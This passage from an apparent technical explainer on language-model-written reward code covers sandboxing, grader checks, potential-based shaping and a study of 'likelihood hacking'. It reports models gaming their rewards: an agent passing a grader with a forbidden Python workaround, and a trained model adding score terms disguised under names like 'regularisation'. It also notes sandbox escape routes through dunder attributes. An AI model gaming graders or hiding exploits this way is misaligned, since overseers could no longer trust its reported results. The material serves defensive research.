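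The best controller passed every safety test but stalled in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the conditions used to develop it. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At a thickness of 5.400015 mm, it needed to remove 3.400015 mm, just over the permitted 3.4 mm, so it skipped the finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignored any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the episode ended. The audit included 11 requirements specific to steel rolling, such as never making the slab too thin, but none required progress. As Siboni and colleagues point out, one extra line requiring a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever one is possible and still needed would have caught the stall, but somebody has to anticipate the failure to write that line.

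The audit software had faults too. In its test inputs, the list of permitted actions differed from the simulator's, so it wrongly flagged 22 controllers for unsafe or out-of-range actions. Also, when the proof software could not translate a line that changed a variable, it kept using the variable's old value. This produced false proofs for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab always leads to at least as large a reduction. The best controller actually requested 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. After the correction, the software produced no proofs of this property. Developers can guard against such mistakes by running a new check on a few programs that they know to be sound and a few with deliberate faults.

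### Limiting what a program can call

A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs. Wang and colleagues remove most of Python's built-in functions, keeping a few such as `abs`, `min`, `max` and `len`, along with the `math` module. Siboni and colleagues allow only `math` and NumPy. A reward program needs little else, and without file access or imports it cannot easily overwrite the training code or read the clock. Wang and colleagues also run each new program on dummy inputs and allow up to three retries if it fails. Still, in one of their experiments on simulated running and hopping, only 9 of 20 planned runs produced results, because reward programs failed validation.

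Removing built-in functions is weak protection against deliberate attack. Python objects have special attributes, with double underscores in their names, that code can use to reach the removed functions. The syntax-tree checks by Siboni and colleagues therefore flag any use of these attributes. A separate process or container with no network access and a time limit gives stronger protection and also stops endless loops.

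Some systems restrict the programming language as a side effect of making reward code faster. Eureka's prompt asks for code that works with TorchScript, a subset of Python that the machine-learning library PyTorch can compile. The compiler must determine every variable's type before the code runs. It rejects undefined names, variables that change type and calls to most outside libraries, including NumPy, even in branches that a test run would never reach. Compilation is therefore a useful static check, but it does not normally check array sizes, so a program can compile and then fail when it adds two arrays of incompatible sizes. TorchScript also supports PyTorch's random functions, so a program that compiles may still be nondeterministic.

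Google has published similar precautions for AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program with language models and keeps the versions that score well. The program under suspicion there is the one receiving a score, while in reward design it is the one giving the score. Most of the advice in Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* still applies:

- Reject code that uses `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`. The last two can look up or change an attribute by a name that the program assembles while running, which a search for forbidden names would miss.
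- Confirm that the model has changed only the part it was asked to write. For a reward program, this protects the task score and the rules for ending an episode.
- Run the code twice on the same input and compare the results.
- Keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

Running the code twice catches randomness that affects every run but can miss randomness that appears rarely. If a program takes a different branch on 1% of calls, two runs will disagree only about 2% of the time, so it helps to check the syntax tree for calls to random functions as well. Google Cloud also recommends being suspicious of any program that finishes within microseconds, since it may be returning a stored answer. That advice is less useful for reward programs, because a correct one may only need to add a few numbers.

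### Checking graders before training

Developers can also screen the graders of language-model agents. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a check on all 14,601 task environments in a training set for coding agents. Before training, the system built each environment, verified its starting state and checked that the grader could evaluate it. The system removed tasks that failed the same way every time and recorded a reason, but retried a limited number of times when a failure looked like a temporary infrastructure problem. This distinguishes impossible tasks from difficult ones.

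The same system keeps the grader outside the agent's environment until the agent has finished, then copies it in, runs it and deletes it, so the agent cannot read or edit the grader while working. But the agent could have changed the environment in which the grader runs, so the developers must also make sure that the agent has not replaced a tool the grader uses.

Some graders check written answers instead of software, and a small set of operations can test many of their requirements. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model extracts the requirements that code can test exactly, then writes Python checks for them using only text matching, patterns and counting. Code can check a rule such as "use at most 100 words", while a model-based scorer judges whether the tone is friendly. The system runs each check once on a sample answer and regenerates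 the check up to three times if it fails. If no working check remains, the system drops that part of the reward and rescales the rest. This avoids giving every answer a zero, but leaves no code to enforce the requirement.

One successful run shows that a grader executes, but gives little evidence of what it rewards. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to repair a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two data centres and writes the answer to a file. The instructions prohibited a separate Python solution. The agent's C++ program timed out whenever it ran, but the grader checked only that an executable file existed and that the answer file was correct, so a forbidden Python workaround received full reward. A sandbox or syntax check would have found no coding error in the grader. A better grader would delete the answer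 file, run the C++ program and then check the new file.

### What code checks could catch in 49 flawed programs

Two studies of general programming, neither of which examined reward programs, suggest that static checks miss most errors in model-written code. *CodeTD* (2026) attributes about 78% of incorrect programs from modern code models to logical errors, where the code does not do what the prompt asked, and concludes that static analysis tools are "of little help". *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) classifies 500 errors in longer code and finds that 56.2% are logic errors and only 0.6% are syntax errors. Another 38.0% are failures to use required fields, methods or libraries properly. A check against the interface could catch some of these, so static checks may be more useful than the 78% figure suggests.

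Wang and colleagues examined 49 reward programs that their system went on to revise after a short training run. They labelled the main fault in each: excessive reward at every step in 23, a misunderstanding of the environment or its interface in 17, and something else or a mixture in 9. Their system validates each program in a sandbox before training, so all 49 had passed that check despite their faults. Programs that crashed and never recovered could not appear in the sample, so it cannot show how many faults the sandbox removes.

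The 17 misunderstandings, or 35% of the sample, are the most promising target for further code checks. Wang and colleagues give invented fields as one example. A program that looks up an invented field with `get` receives the default value and runs normally, as with `picked_plate` in the kitchen. Comparing the program's field names with the interface would catch invented fields.

Misread action numbers are harder to detect. In MiniGrid, the grid puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, action 0 means turn left, 2 means move forward and 3 means pick something up. A language model may assume that the numbers represent compass directions and write this:

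```python
if action == 3:
    shaped_reward += 0.05  # moving up
```

The code uses a field that exists and a valid number, and it always runs, but it rewards picking things up instead of moving. Replacing the numbers with names such as `PICK_UP` would make the mistake less likely and easier for a reviewer to see. The audit does not report how many of the 17 programs had each type of fault, so 35% is an upper limit for interface checks, and the true share could be much lower.

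Most of the 23 programs with excessive per-step reward contain no coding error. One generated program gave 0.02 for each forward move, and the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. A syntax-tree check could look for this pattern. In another printed program, a flag ensures that the bonus for picking up the key is given only once, but the 0.01 bonus for holding the key has no flag and is added at every step until the door opens. The prompt called for one-time bonuses, so a checker could fairly report the second one. The same rule would also report many useful rewards for robots, which often depend on distance or speed at every step, so it would work better as a warning to look closer than as a reason to reject a program.

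The labels are uncertain. Wang and colleagues assigned them using their own categories and did not measure agreement between independent human reviewers. When another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same 49 programs, it agreed on 35. It identified all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of excessive per-step reward, and it placed the other eight in the rare or mixed categories. The mix of faults also depends on the tasks. Misunderstandings were the main fault in the grid puzzles and excessive per-step reward was the main fault in the simulated robot tasks, so a different set of environments would change how much an interface check could catch.

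## Reward forms that leave the best policy unchanged

The agent on DoorKey-8×8 walked in circles when its reward program gave it 0.02 for each forward move, because collecting that bonus indefinitely would be worth more than solving the puzzle. Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a bonus of 0.02 at every step, forever, would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. Solving the puzzle is worth at most 1. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the puzzle's documentation page, gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (step_count / max_steps) for success and 0 for failure.

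The agent can't collect the full 2, because each turn uses a step and earns nothing. But repeating a circle of 12 forward moves and 4 turns for several hundred steps still earns about 1.5. An agent that reaches the goal at step 20 gets at most 0.82 for it, plus less than 0.4 in bonuses before the episode ends. Circling is therefore the better policy under this reward. Clipping would not help, because the 0.02 bonus is well within any sensible limit.

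### How a potential cancels out

Potential-based shaping pays the agent for changes in progress instead of for activity. It uses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. (The capital letter distinguishes it from φ, the function that supplies the features.) When the agent moves from state s to state s', the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent earns something when the potential rises and pays it back when the potential falls. To see what this adds up to, number the steps from 0 and let s_T be the state in which the episode ends. After discounting, the first three shaping rewards are:

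- step 0: γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)
- step 1: γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)
- step 2: γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)

The agent gains γΦ(s_1) at step 0 and loses exactly the same amount at step 1. It gains γ²Φ(s_2) at step 1 and loses it at step 2. This continues to the end of the episode, when only two terms are left:

total shaping = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero at the end, the total is just −Φ(s_0). The agent cannot change this number, because the starting state is fixed before it acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the policies stay in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the best policies. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, stress that this holds for any potential, even a badly wrong one.

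In the key task, Φ might be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent holds the key, 0.6 once the door is open and 0 when the episode ends. Suppose the agent takes the key at step 6, opens the door at step 13 and reaches the goal at step 20.

| Step | Event | Φ before and after | F at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Walks to the key | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Picks up the key | 0, 0.3 | +0.297 |
| 7–12 | Carries the key | 0.3, 0.3 | −0.003 |
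| 13 | Opens the door | 0.3, 0.6 | +0.294 |
| 14–19 | Walks to the goal | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.006 |
| 20 | Reaches the goal | 0.6, 0 | −0.6 |

The discounted shaping rewards add up to 0, so the return is 0.82, the same as without shaping. But the agent now gets a signal at step 6, long before it first reaches the goal.

The agent gets no reward for walking in circles before it has the key, and −0.003 per step afterwards. It gets 0.297 for picking up the key and −0.3 for dropping it one step later, which is −0.297 after one step of discounting. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

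Because the ranking of all policies stays the same, the result also applies to policies with limited sensors. In simulation, Φ could use the hidden distance `cup_to_mark` without changing which policy is best among those that cannot observe the cup.

### Having the language model write only the potential

A language model that writes a whole reward program can easily get the form wrong, for instance by leaving out the discount or adding a bonus that the agent never pays back. Developers can avoid this by asking the model for Φ alone and computing F with fixed code:

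```python
def potential(x):                      # written by the language model
    if x["door_open"]:
        return 0.6
    return 0.3 if x["holding_key"] else 0.0

def shaping(x, x_next, ended):         # fixed code
    after = 0.0 if ended else potential(x_next)
    return 0.99 * after - potential(x)
```

The potential should use only features that describe a single state, such as `holding_key`, not a change between two states, such as `picked_up_key`.

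Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, divide the work this way for simulated robot arms. GPT-4o first splits the task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it. It then writes one Python function that determines the current subtask from the state, and another that measures overall progress and serves as Φ. Fixed code computes the shaping reward and adds a bonus for success. The system needs a single exchange with the language model, whereas Eureka searches through hundreds of programs. On two difficult tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. The policy also receives an encoded description of the current subtask, so these success rates do not measure the effect of the reward form alone.

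Müller and Kudenko provide a more direct comparison, although their potential is a trained network instead of a program. A small vision-language model judges which image in a pair is closer to the goal. The network learns from those judgements, and its output, mapped to a fixed range, becomes Φ. An existing method, RL-VLM-F, uses a network trained on the same kind of judgements directly as the reward. Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to that reward to make the two methods comparable.

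Across seven tasks, only 48% to 75% of the judgements were correct, and always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. On the five tasks where the judgements beat that baseline, the potential sped up learning compared with the task reward alone. The direct reward helped about as much on two of those tasks but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. The theory predicts this, since errors in a direct reward, unlike errors in a potential, can change the best policy. The comparison used five training runs per method on each task.

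The language model can also supply the potential without writing any code. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, describe a design in which the model reads a description of the state and returns a score between 0 and 1 for progress on the current subgoal. They point out that Eureka and Text2Reward, whose programs can take any form, don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But the scoring requires about two calls to the language model per step. Training would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they switched the shaping off in their only reinforcement learning experiment. A potential written as code takes almost no compute to evaluate, so it is more practical for long training runs.

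### Where the cancellation fails

Ordinary training code can invalidate the derivation in several places. The easiest to overlook is the end of the episode, where the potential has to be zero. Suppose the language model mistakenly assigns a potential of 3 to standing beside the key and 0 to everything else, and the fixed code does not reset the potential to zero at the end. An agent that stands beside the key until time runs out after 100 steps keeps 0.99^100 × 3, or about 1.10. Reaching the goal at step 20 is worth 0.82, so the best policy is to stand beside the key.

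The DoorKey failure is closely related. A simpler version of that program would pay 0.02 at every step. F pays the same amount if Φ is −2 in every state, because 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. If the potential were zero at the end of the episode, the last step would pay 2 instead of 0.02. The discounted total would then be 2 however long the episode lasted, so an agent would lose nothing by finishing early. The bonus is harmful because it stops when the agent reaches the goal, and no final payment makes up for the bonuses the agent would have collected by continuing.

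Zhang and colleagues claim that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but their published formula does not set Φ to zero at the end of an episode. If the episode ends in success, the leftover Φ term mostly adds to the success bonus. If it ends on a time limit, the term rewards the robot for being nearly finished, so a policy that always gets close could score higher than one that takes a risk and sometimes succeeds.

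Hounwanou and colleagues check their proof on a small example that has the same gap. Two forward moves lead from the first state to the end and earn a reward of 1. A "stay" action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state, and γ is 0.9. The best return is 0.90 without shaping and 0.71 with a potential of 1 in every state. If the potential at the end were zero, shaping would lower the return by 1, to −0.10. The difference of 0.81 between 0.71 and −0.10 is the leftover term, γ²Φ(s_2).

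The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward. It changes under a constant potential of −3, because finishing is then worth 1.47, while cycling between the first two states forever is worth about 2.53. Their system would not produce this potential, because its scores are never negative, but their proposition covers any bounded function.

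Some learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and estimate what the agent would have earned by continuing. With these algorithms, the potential should keep its normal value at the cut-off, because the episode has not really ended.

The shaping code must also use the same discount factor as the learner. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential for training language models, lists this condition. Suppose the learner's γ is 0.99, holding the key has a potential of 10, and the shaping code leaves out γ. Picking up the key then adds 10 to the return, and dropping it a step later subtracts only 9.9 after discounting. The agent gains 0.1 from the first cycle, and a discounted total of about 5 if it repeats the cycle forever.

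Clipping F can do similar damage. Suppose the potential rises by 1 in each of three steps and then falls by 3 in a single step that completes a loop. Clipping F to between −1 and 1 reduces the penalty for the last step to 1, so the agent gains about 2 on every loop. Developers who want bounded rewards should clip Φ instead.

A developer can catch all of these mistakes in seconds by playing random actions until the episode ends, adding up the discounted shaping rewards and comparing the sum with −Φ(s_0). If the two numbers differ by more than rounding error, something in the code has broken the cancellation. A few episodes should include large drops in potential, since otherwise clipping may not affect the sum.

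### Potentials that change, and several agents

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. Müller and Kudenko keep retraining theirs and cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds for potentials that vary over time. *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential and warns that the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy.

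Both positions are consistent with the derivation. The terms cancel only if the number subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the number added when it arrived. If Φ is updated in between and the code recomputes Φ(s) with the new version, the two numbers differ. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recomputing the shaping rewards for all stored experience after every update, so the learner does not mix two versions. Even then, the rewards it learns from keep changing. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

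A potential may also depend on history if that history is part of the state. For example, the program might store whether the agent has ever held the key. Φ then takes the old stored value with s and the new one with s', and the terms cancel as before.

Hounwanou and colleagues run into trouble here because their potential depends on the current subgoal. Their formula uses the same subgoal on both sides of a step:

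F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

When the agent completes a subgoal, its score is about 1. At the next step the system switches to a new subgoal, whose score may be close to 0. The agent received credit for the old subgoal on arrival, but only the new subgoal's score is subtracted afterward, so the agent keeps most of the credit. If it can trigger such switches repeatedly, it can collect this credit each time. Using the new subgoal g' with s' would restore the cancellation. But the potential would then fall each time the agent completed a subgoal, so it would be better for Φ to add 1 for every subgoal already completed.

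Letting a language model write any reward and converting it to potential form afterwards may not preserve the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a general conversion that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015, using potentials that also depend on the action and the time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the best policy. They proposed reducing the shaping reward to zero during training, so that by the end the agent learns from the task reward alone.

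With several agents, the best policy for each one depends on what the others do. The guarantee therefore concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Urgun and Gungor cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. This guarantee does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In a kitchen where one cook can reach only the ingredients and the other only the serving hatch, neither can deliver a soup while the other does nothing. Both doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, with or without shaping. Urgun and Gungor's own reward programs can take any form and their outputs are clipped, so the proof does not apply to them.

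### One-time bonuses

Many reward programs written by language models pay a bonus the first time the agent reaches a milestone:

```python
if x["holding_key"] and not state["had_key"]:
    reward += 0.2
    state["had_key"] = True
```

The flag stops the agent from collecting the bonus more than once, but nothing later subtracts the 0.2, so the bonus can still change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues write that one-time bonuses "can still change trajectory preferences".

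Suppose the room also contains a spare key that does not fit the door, and the program gives a reward of 0.2 for picking it up. An agent that ignores the spare key and reaches the goal at step 20 earns 0.82 (leaving aside any other bonuses). An agent that picks it up at step 5 and reaches the goal at step 30 earns 0.19 for the key and 0.74 for the goal, for a total of 0.93, so the detour is now the better policy. If the program instead used a potential that rose by 0.2 when the agent took the spare key and returned to zero at the end, an agent that took the detour would earn only 0.74.

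One-time bonuses have a weaker guarantee. If the bonuses are never negative and add up to at most B over an episode, the policy that maximizes task return plus bonuses loses at most B of the task return. If it lost more, the best policy for the task would have a higher total even with the bonuses included. In the example, B is 0.2 and the actual loss is 0.08. For the forward-move bonus, B is close to 2, which is more than the maximum task return, so the bound gives no protection.

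Whether B is small enough depends on the task. In a puzzle that requires taking the key and opening the door, every successful policy collects both bonuses, and the bonuses mostly affect how soon the agent reaches each milestone. Bonuses are riskier when they reward optional events or when reaching a milestone quickly makes later success less likely.

A similar choice comes up in training language models to write code over several attempts. *COBALT* (2026) reports that rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed taught models to keep producing partly correct programs. The final design uses stages for correctness and adds a smaller term:

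0.1 × (pass rate of the new program − best earlier pass rate)

Repeating a half-correct program earns nothing from this term, and a worse program receives a negative reward. Like a one-time bonus, the term rewards only new progress, but the agent keeps that reward at the end.

### Wrong task scores and slow learning

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task score, whatever that score measures. If a grader gives full marks for a forged `results.json`, forging the file is as good a policy after shaping as before.

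The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which training may never find. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, starting from a guess. Zhang and colleagues restate the result that adding potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to these starting guesses and training on the task reward alone. The equivalence is exact for a learner that stores a separate estimate for every state and action, but not for a neural network. A good potential therefore speeds up learning by making the starting guesses more accurate, but a bad one adds errors that training has to correct. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

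Müller and Kudenko tested how bad this becomes in practice. On a door-opening task, they replaced the vision-language model with judgements of known accuracy and trained 20 times at each accuracy level. When most judgements were wrong, the agent did worse early in training than with the task reward alone. But even when every judgement was wrong, it still learned the task and eventually did better than without shaping. They suggest that the misleading rewards made the agent explore more. However, this was one fairly simple task, where the agent could still find the goal by chance. In a long puzzle like DoorKey, a potential that drew the agent away from the key might keep it from ever receiving a task reward.

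The absolute level of the potential affects learning speed but not which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's starting estimates and the task reward, and that shifting the potential up or down can improve it. Adding a constant c to the potential of every nonterminal state changes the reward by −(1 − γ)c on each step that doesn't end the episode. With a positive potential, a step that makes no progress gives a small negative reward, which encourages a learner whose estimates start at zero to try something else. With a negative potential, the same step gives a small positive reward, and the learner may repeat it for a long time before discovering that finishing gives a larger one.

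A potential can also be too high. In the table above, the agent loses 0.6 on reaching the goal and receives 1 for success, so its reward for the last step is 0.4. If the potential just before the goal were 3, that reward would be −2. The total over the episode would still be correct, but an agent early in training could learn to avoid the goal because of the negative reward. Müller and Kudenko therefore keep their potential below 0.9 when success is worth 1, so that the reward for reaching the goal is always positive.

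## A restricted language that rules out one exploit by proof

Potential-based shaping provides a guarantee about a reward by restricting its form. Another way is to restrict the programming language so that nobody can write the exploit in it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for programs that describe statistical models.

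In this setting, a language model receives a task description and writes a program to explain some data, such as a few coin flips. Running the program gives a likelihood, the probability of the data according to that program. The logarithm of the likelihood is the language model's reward. Unlike in Eureka, where GPT-4 wrote rewards for a separate robot policy, the model in training writes the code that computes its own reward. It can therefore increase its reward either by describing the data better or by tampering with the calculation.

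### Sampling, observing and scoring

A probabilistic program keeps a running total, the log-likelihood, and uses three special operations:

- Sampling draws an unknown quantity from a distribution, such as the bias of a coin. It leaves the total unchanged.
- Observing takes a data point and a distribution, and adds the log of the probability that the distribution gives to that data point.
- Scoring adds any number to the total.

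Here is a small example in simplified notation:

```python
def model(flip):
    bias = sample(uniform(0, 1))
    observe(flip, coin(bias))
    score(3)
```

Software called an inference engine computes the average likelihood over all possible biases. Without the last line, the likelihood is 0.5 for both heads and tails, so the reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The last line adds 3 whatever the flip was, which raises the reward to about 2.31 without improving the program's predictions of the coin.

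Statisticians have legitimate uses for scoring: they use it to write distributions that the language lacks or to include expert knowledge. Karwowski and colleagues list ways to add arbitrary terms to the likelihood in PyMC, Stan, Pyro and several other common languages.

### Likelihoods that do not add up to 1

A simpler program treats the coin as fair. It gives heads and tails likelihoods of 0.5 each, which add up to 1, and its reward is log 0.5 either way. Suppose the program adds the fair-coin distribution to itself before observing the flip. Heads and tails then each have a likelihood of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as if both were certain. The likelihoods add up to 2, and the reward rises to log 1 = 0 either way.

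Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking by this total. Let Z(y) be the likelihood that a program gives to data y. An honest program satisfies

sum of Z(y) over all possible data y = 1

for every setting of its other inputs, such as the known predictor in a regression. If the total differs from 1 for even one setting, the program hacks. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

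The definition does not involve the reward, and some programs that meet it earn less than an honest one. Observing the same fair coin flip twice gives a likelihood of 0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails, so the total is 0.5 and the reward falls to −1.39. With continuous data, observing the same value twice can raise the reward, because a probability density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, so observing a value there twice raises the likelihood from about 4 to about 16.

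When a program's probabilities total 1, its reward measures what the designers want. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Among honest programs that predict one flip, the highest average reward is −0.61, and a program earns it only by giving heads a probability of 0.7. The doubled fair coin earns 0 on every flip. More generally, Karwowski and colleagues show that an honest program's expected reward on new data is a constant minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so an honest program maximises its expected reward by matching the true distribution.

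The argument requires scoring programs on data that their author has not seen. A program that gives probability 1 to the exact flips in a training set has a total probability of 1, so it doesn't hack by this definition, but it has only memorised the answer. The theoretical setup prevents this by scoring on new data, but the main experiment used the likelihood of the training data as the reward.

### Three rules and a proof

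The paper defines a safe fragment, which is the part of the language that remains under three rules:

1. The program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, the program may use its value freely.
2. The program may not use the scoring operation.
3. The program may not add distributions together. It may still mix them with weights that add up to 1.

When a program branches, both branches must observe the same data, and the choice of branch may not depend on a data point that the program has not yet observed. *RefineStat* (2025) also constrains the probabilistic programs that a language model writes, but to make them valid and accurate rather than to block exploits.

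The table applies the rules to six programs for a single coin flip.

| Program | Z(heads) | Z(tails) | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the flip with a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| Add the fair-coin distribution to itself, then observe | 1 | 1 | 2 | Breaks rule 3 |
| Observe with a fair coin, then score 3 | 10.04 | 10.04 | 20.09 | Breaks rule 2 |
| Observe the same flip twice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Breaks rule 1 |
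| Never observe the flip | 1 | 1 | 2 | Breaks rule 1 |
| Read the flip, predict that result with certainty, then observe | 1 | 1 | 2 | Breaks rule 1 |

The rules apply to the program's text, so a checker does not have to calculate any of these totals. In one of the paper's regression examples, the bonus comes from a formula that adds about 50 to the log-likelihood when the slope is near 0 and almost nothing when the slope is well above 5. Under Rule 2, the checker rejects this program without evaluating the formula.

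The theorem is that every program in the safe fragment has a total of exactly 1 for all values of its inputs. It therefore holds no matter how skilled the program's author is or how long training continues.

The proof goes through each way of building a program and shows that the total stays at 1. A program that only samples or returns a value uses no data and has a likelihood of 1. A program that observes one data point takes its likelihood from a proper distribution, whose probabilities over the possible values add up to 1.

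The other cases combine smaller programs. Suppose one part of a program observes a coin flip and gives heads a probability of 0.5. The next part observes a second flip and gives heads a probability of 0.8 if the first flip was heads, or 0.3 if it was tails.

| First flip | Second flip heads | Second flip tails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Tails | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 |

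Summing over the second flip leaves only the likelihood of the first, because the probabilities in each prediction for the second flip add up to 1. The likelihoods of the first flip's two outcomes then add up to 1 as well. The same argument works for a longer program, one data point at a time. Rule 1 ensures that each part handles different data, rule 3 that the probabilities in each prediction add up to 1, and rule 2 that nothing else enters the total. For a branch, the likelihood is a weighted average of two alternatives that each have a total of 1, so its total is also 1.

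The theorem covers an idealised language with exact real numbers and no recursion. On a real computer, arithmetic can overflow, and inference engines usually only estimate the likelihood. A program with a total of 1 might still exploit those errors.

The rules also reject some harmless code. One generated program observed its flips a second time with a uniform distribution, which adds log 1 = 0 and changes nothing. The program contained a real exploit elsewhere, but rule 1 would reject the second observation even without that exploit.

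### How quickly exploits appeared

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for statistical modelling. The data were three flips of a coin with a random bias. At each training step, the model wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts. The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced programs whose reward was above the average for their prompt. They did two training runs, which lasted 29 and 28 steps.

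Three flips have only eight possible results, so the researchers could estimate the likelihood of each and add them up. They flagged a program if its total was more than about 5% away from 1. This test for hacking did not depend on the rules of the safe fragment.

By step 5, the test had found likelihood hacking in both runs, in one of eight programs checked each time. The paper's catalogue includes earlier cases, such as a program from step 0 with a reward of 7.62 and one from step 1 with the maximum reward of 20. Since step 0 is the first batch, the model could probably write such exploits before training had changed it. The prompt also made these exploits easier to find by listing PyMC's scoring function, `pm.Potential`, among the permitted constructs.

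In some programs, the added terms had names such as "regularisation" or "bias_prior", so a reviewer could mistake them for ordinary statistical practice. The simplest exploit added a constant of 9.21, which multiplied the likelihood of every result by about 10,000.

Exploits with large rewards remained rare. An honest program cannot earn a positive reward here, because the probability of three flips is never above 1. In the first run, 64 of 17,522 working programs earned a positive reward, and in the second, 42 of 17,042 did. Those counts miss weaker hacks. One program added log 4, which multiplied its total probability by four, but its reward was still −0.51. `pm.Potential` appeared in 4.6% and 3.6% of working programs, while a simple classifier flagged 0.79% of programs from seven untrained models. That comparison is rough, because the model being trained was not among the seven and the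 two measures count different things. The runs are good evidence that exploits appear early, but they ended before the model was using them regularly.

A longer experiment had a similar outcome. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote regression programs in Stan for 200 training steps. One program added its squared prediction errors to the log-likelihood, so its reward rose as its predictions got worse. It received a reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. This program's likelihood grows without limit as the data moves away from the prediction, so its integral over the data is infinite. But the share of program groups containing a hack did not clearly rise during training, and the model settled on a small set of ordinary programs.

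### SafePyMC, SafeStan and a language-model judge

The researchers built two checkers that apply the rules to real languages. SafePyMC inspects the statistical model that a PyMC program constructs, whereas the syntax-tree checks for reward code inspect the source. SafePyMC rejects scoring terms, unrestricted custom densities and observations that do not use the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one honest program.

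This is an easy test, because the researchers chose the 20 exploits from the programs with the highest rewards, and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to reject them all. In a larger check of 37,339 working programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had earned a positive reward. Neither result measures how often it rejects legitimate programs. The three things it rejects do not include observing the same data twice. Karwowski and colleagues point out that no such checker can be complete, because Python code can alter its own objects while running.

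Stan has a stricter syntax, so a static check can cover more. The full SafeStan check aims to accept only programs with a total of 1. While training a model to write PyMC, the researchers translated each program into Stan, searched its text for suspicious terms and ran a lightweight version of the checker, but not the full compiler check.

This gate ran for 12 training steps and 4,800 programs. Of these, 250 failed to run in PyMC, and the other 4,550 all translated into Stan. The gate penalised eight programs, of which three contained forbidden code and five only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment. A program that cannot be translated skips the check and keeps its reward. None did so in this run, but a model trained for longer could learn to write PyMC code that has no Stan equivalent. Giving untranslatable programs no reward would remove this loophole, but some legitimate programs would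 also lose their reward.

In a separate run of 12 steps, the language model GPT-5.2 judged the programs instead. Of 9,600 programs, 9,203 ran and went to the judge, which labelled five as likelihood hacking and the rest as honest. Three of the five received a penalty of 100, which applied only when the judge's confidence was at least 0.8, and the other two kept their reward.

One of the three added log(1 + exp(−d × n)), where d is the number of flips. With d = 3 and n at least 1, this term is less than 0.05, which would have been too small for the numerical test to flag, so the judge evidently responded to the form of the code. The safe fragment would also reject the term because of its form, but its rules give the same verdict every time and don't depend on a confidence threshold.

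The two runs cannot show which method works better. They covered different programs, and nobody knows how many hacks either method missed. The researchers did apply the numerical test to samples from several runs:

| Runs | Programs tested | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Six without a gate | 961 | 11 |
| One or more with the judge | 420 | 0 |
| One or more with SafeStan | 218 | 0 |

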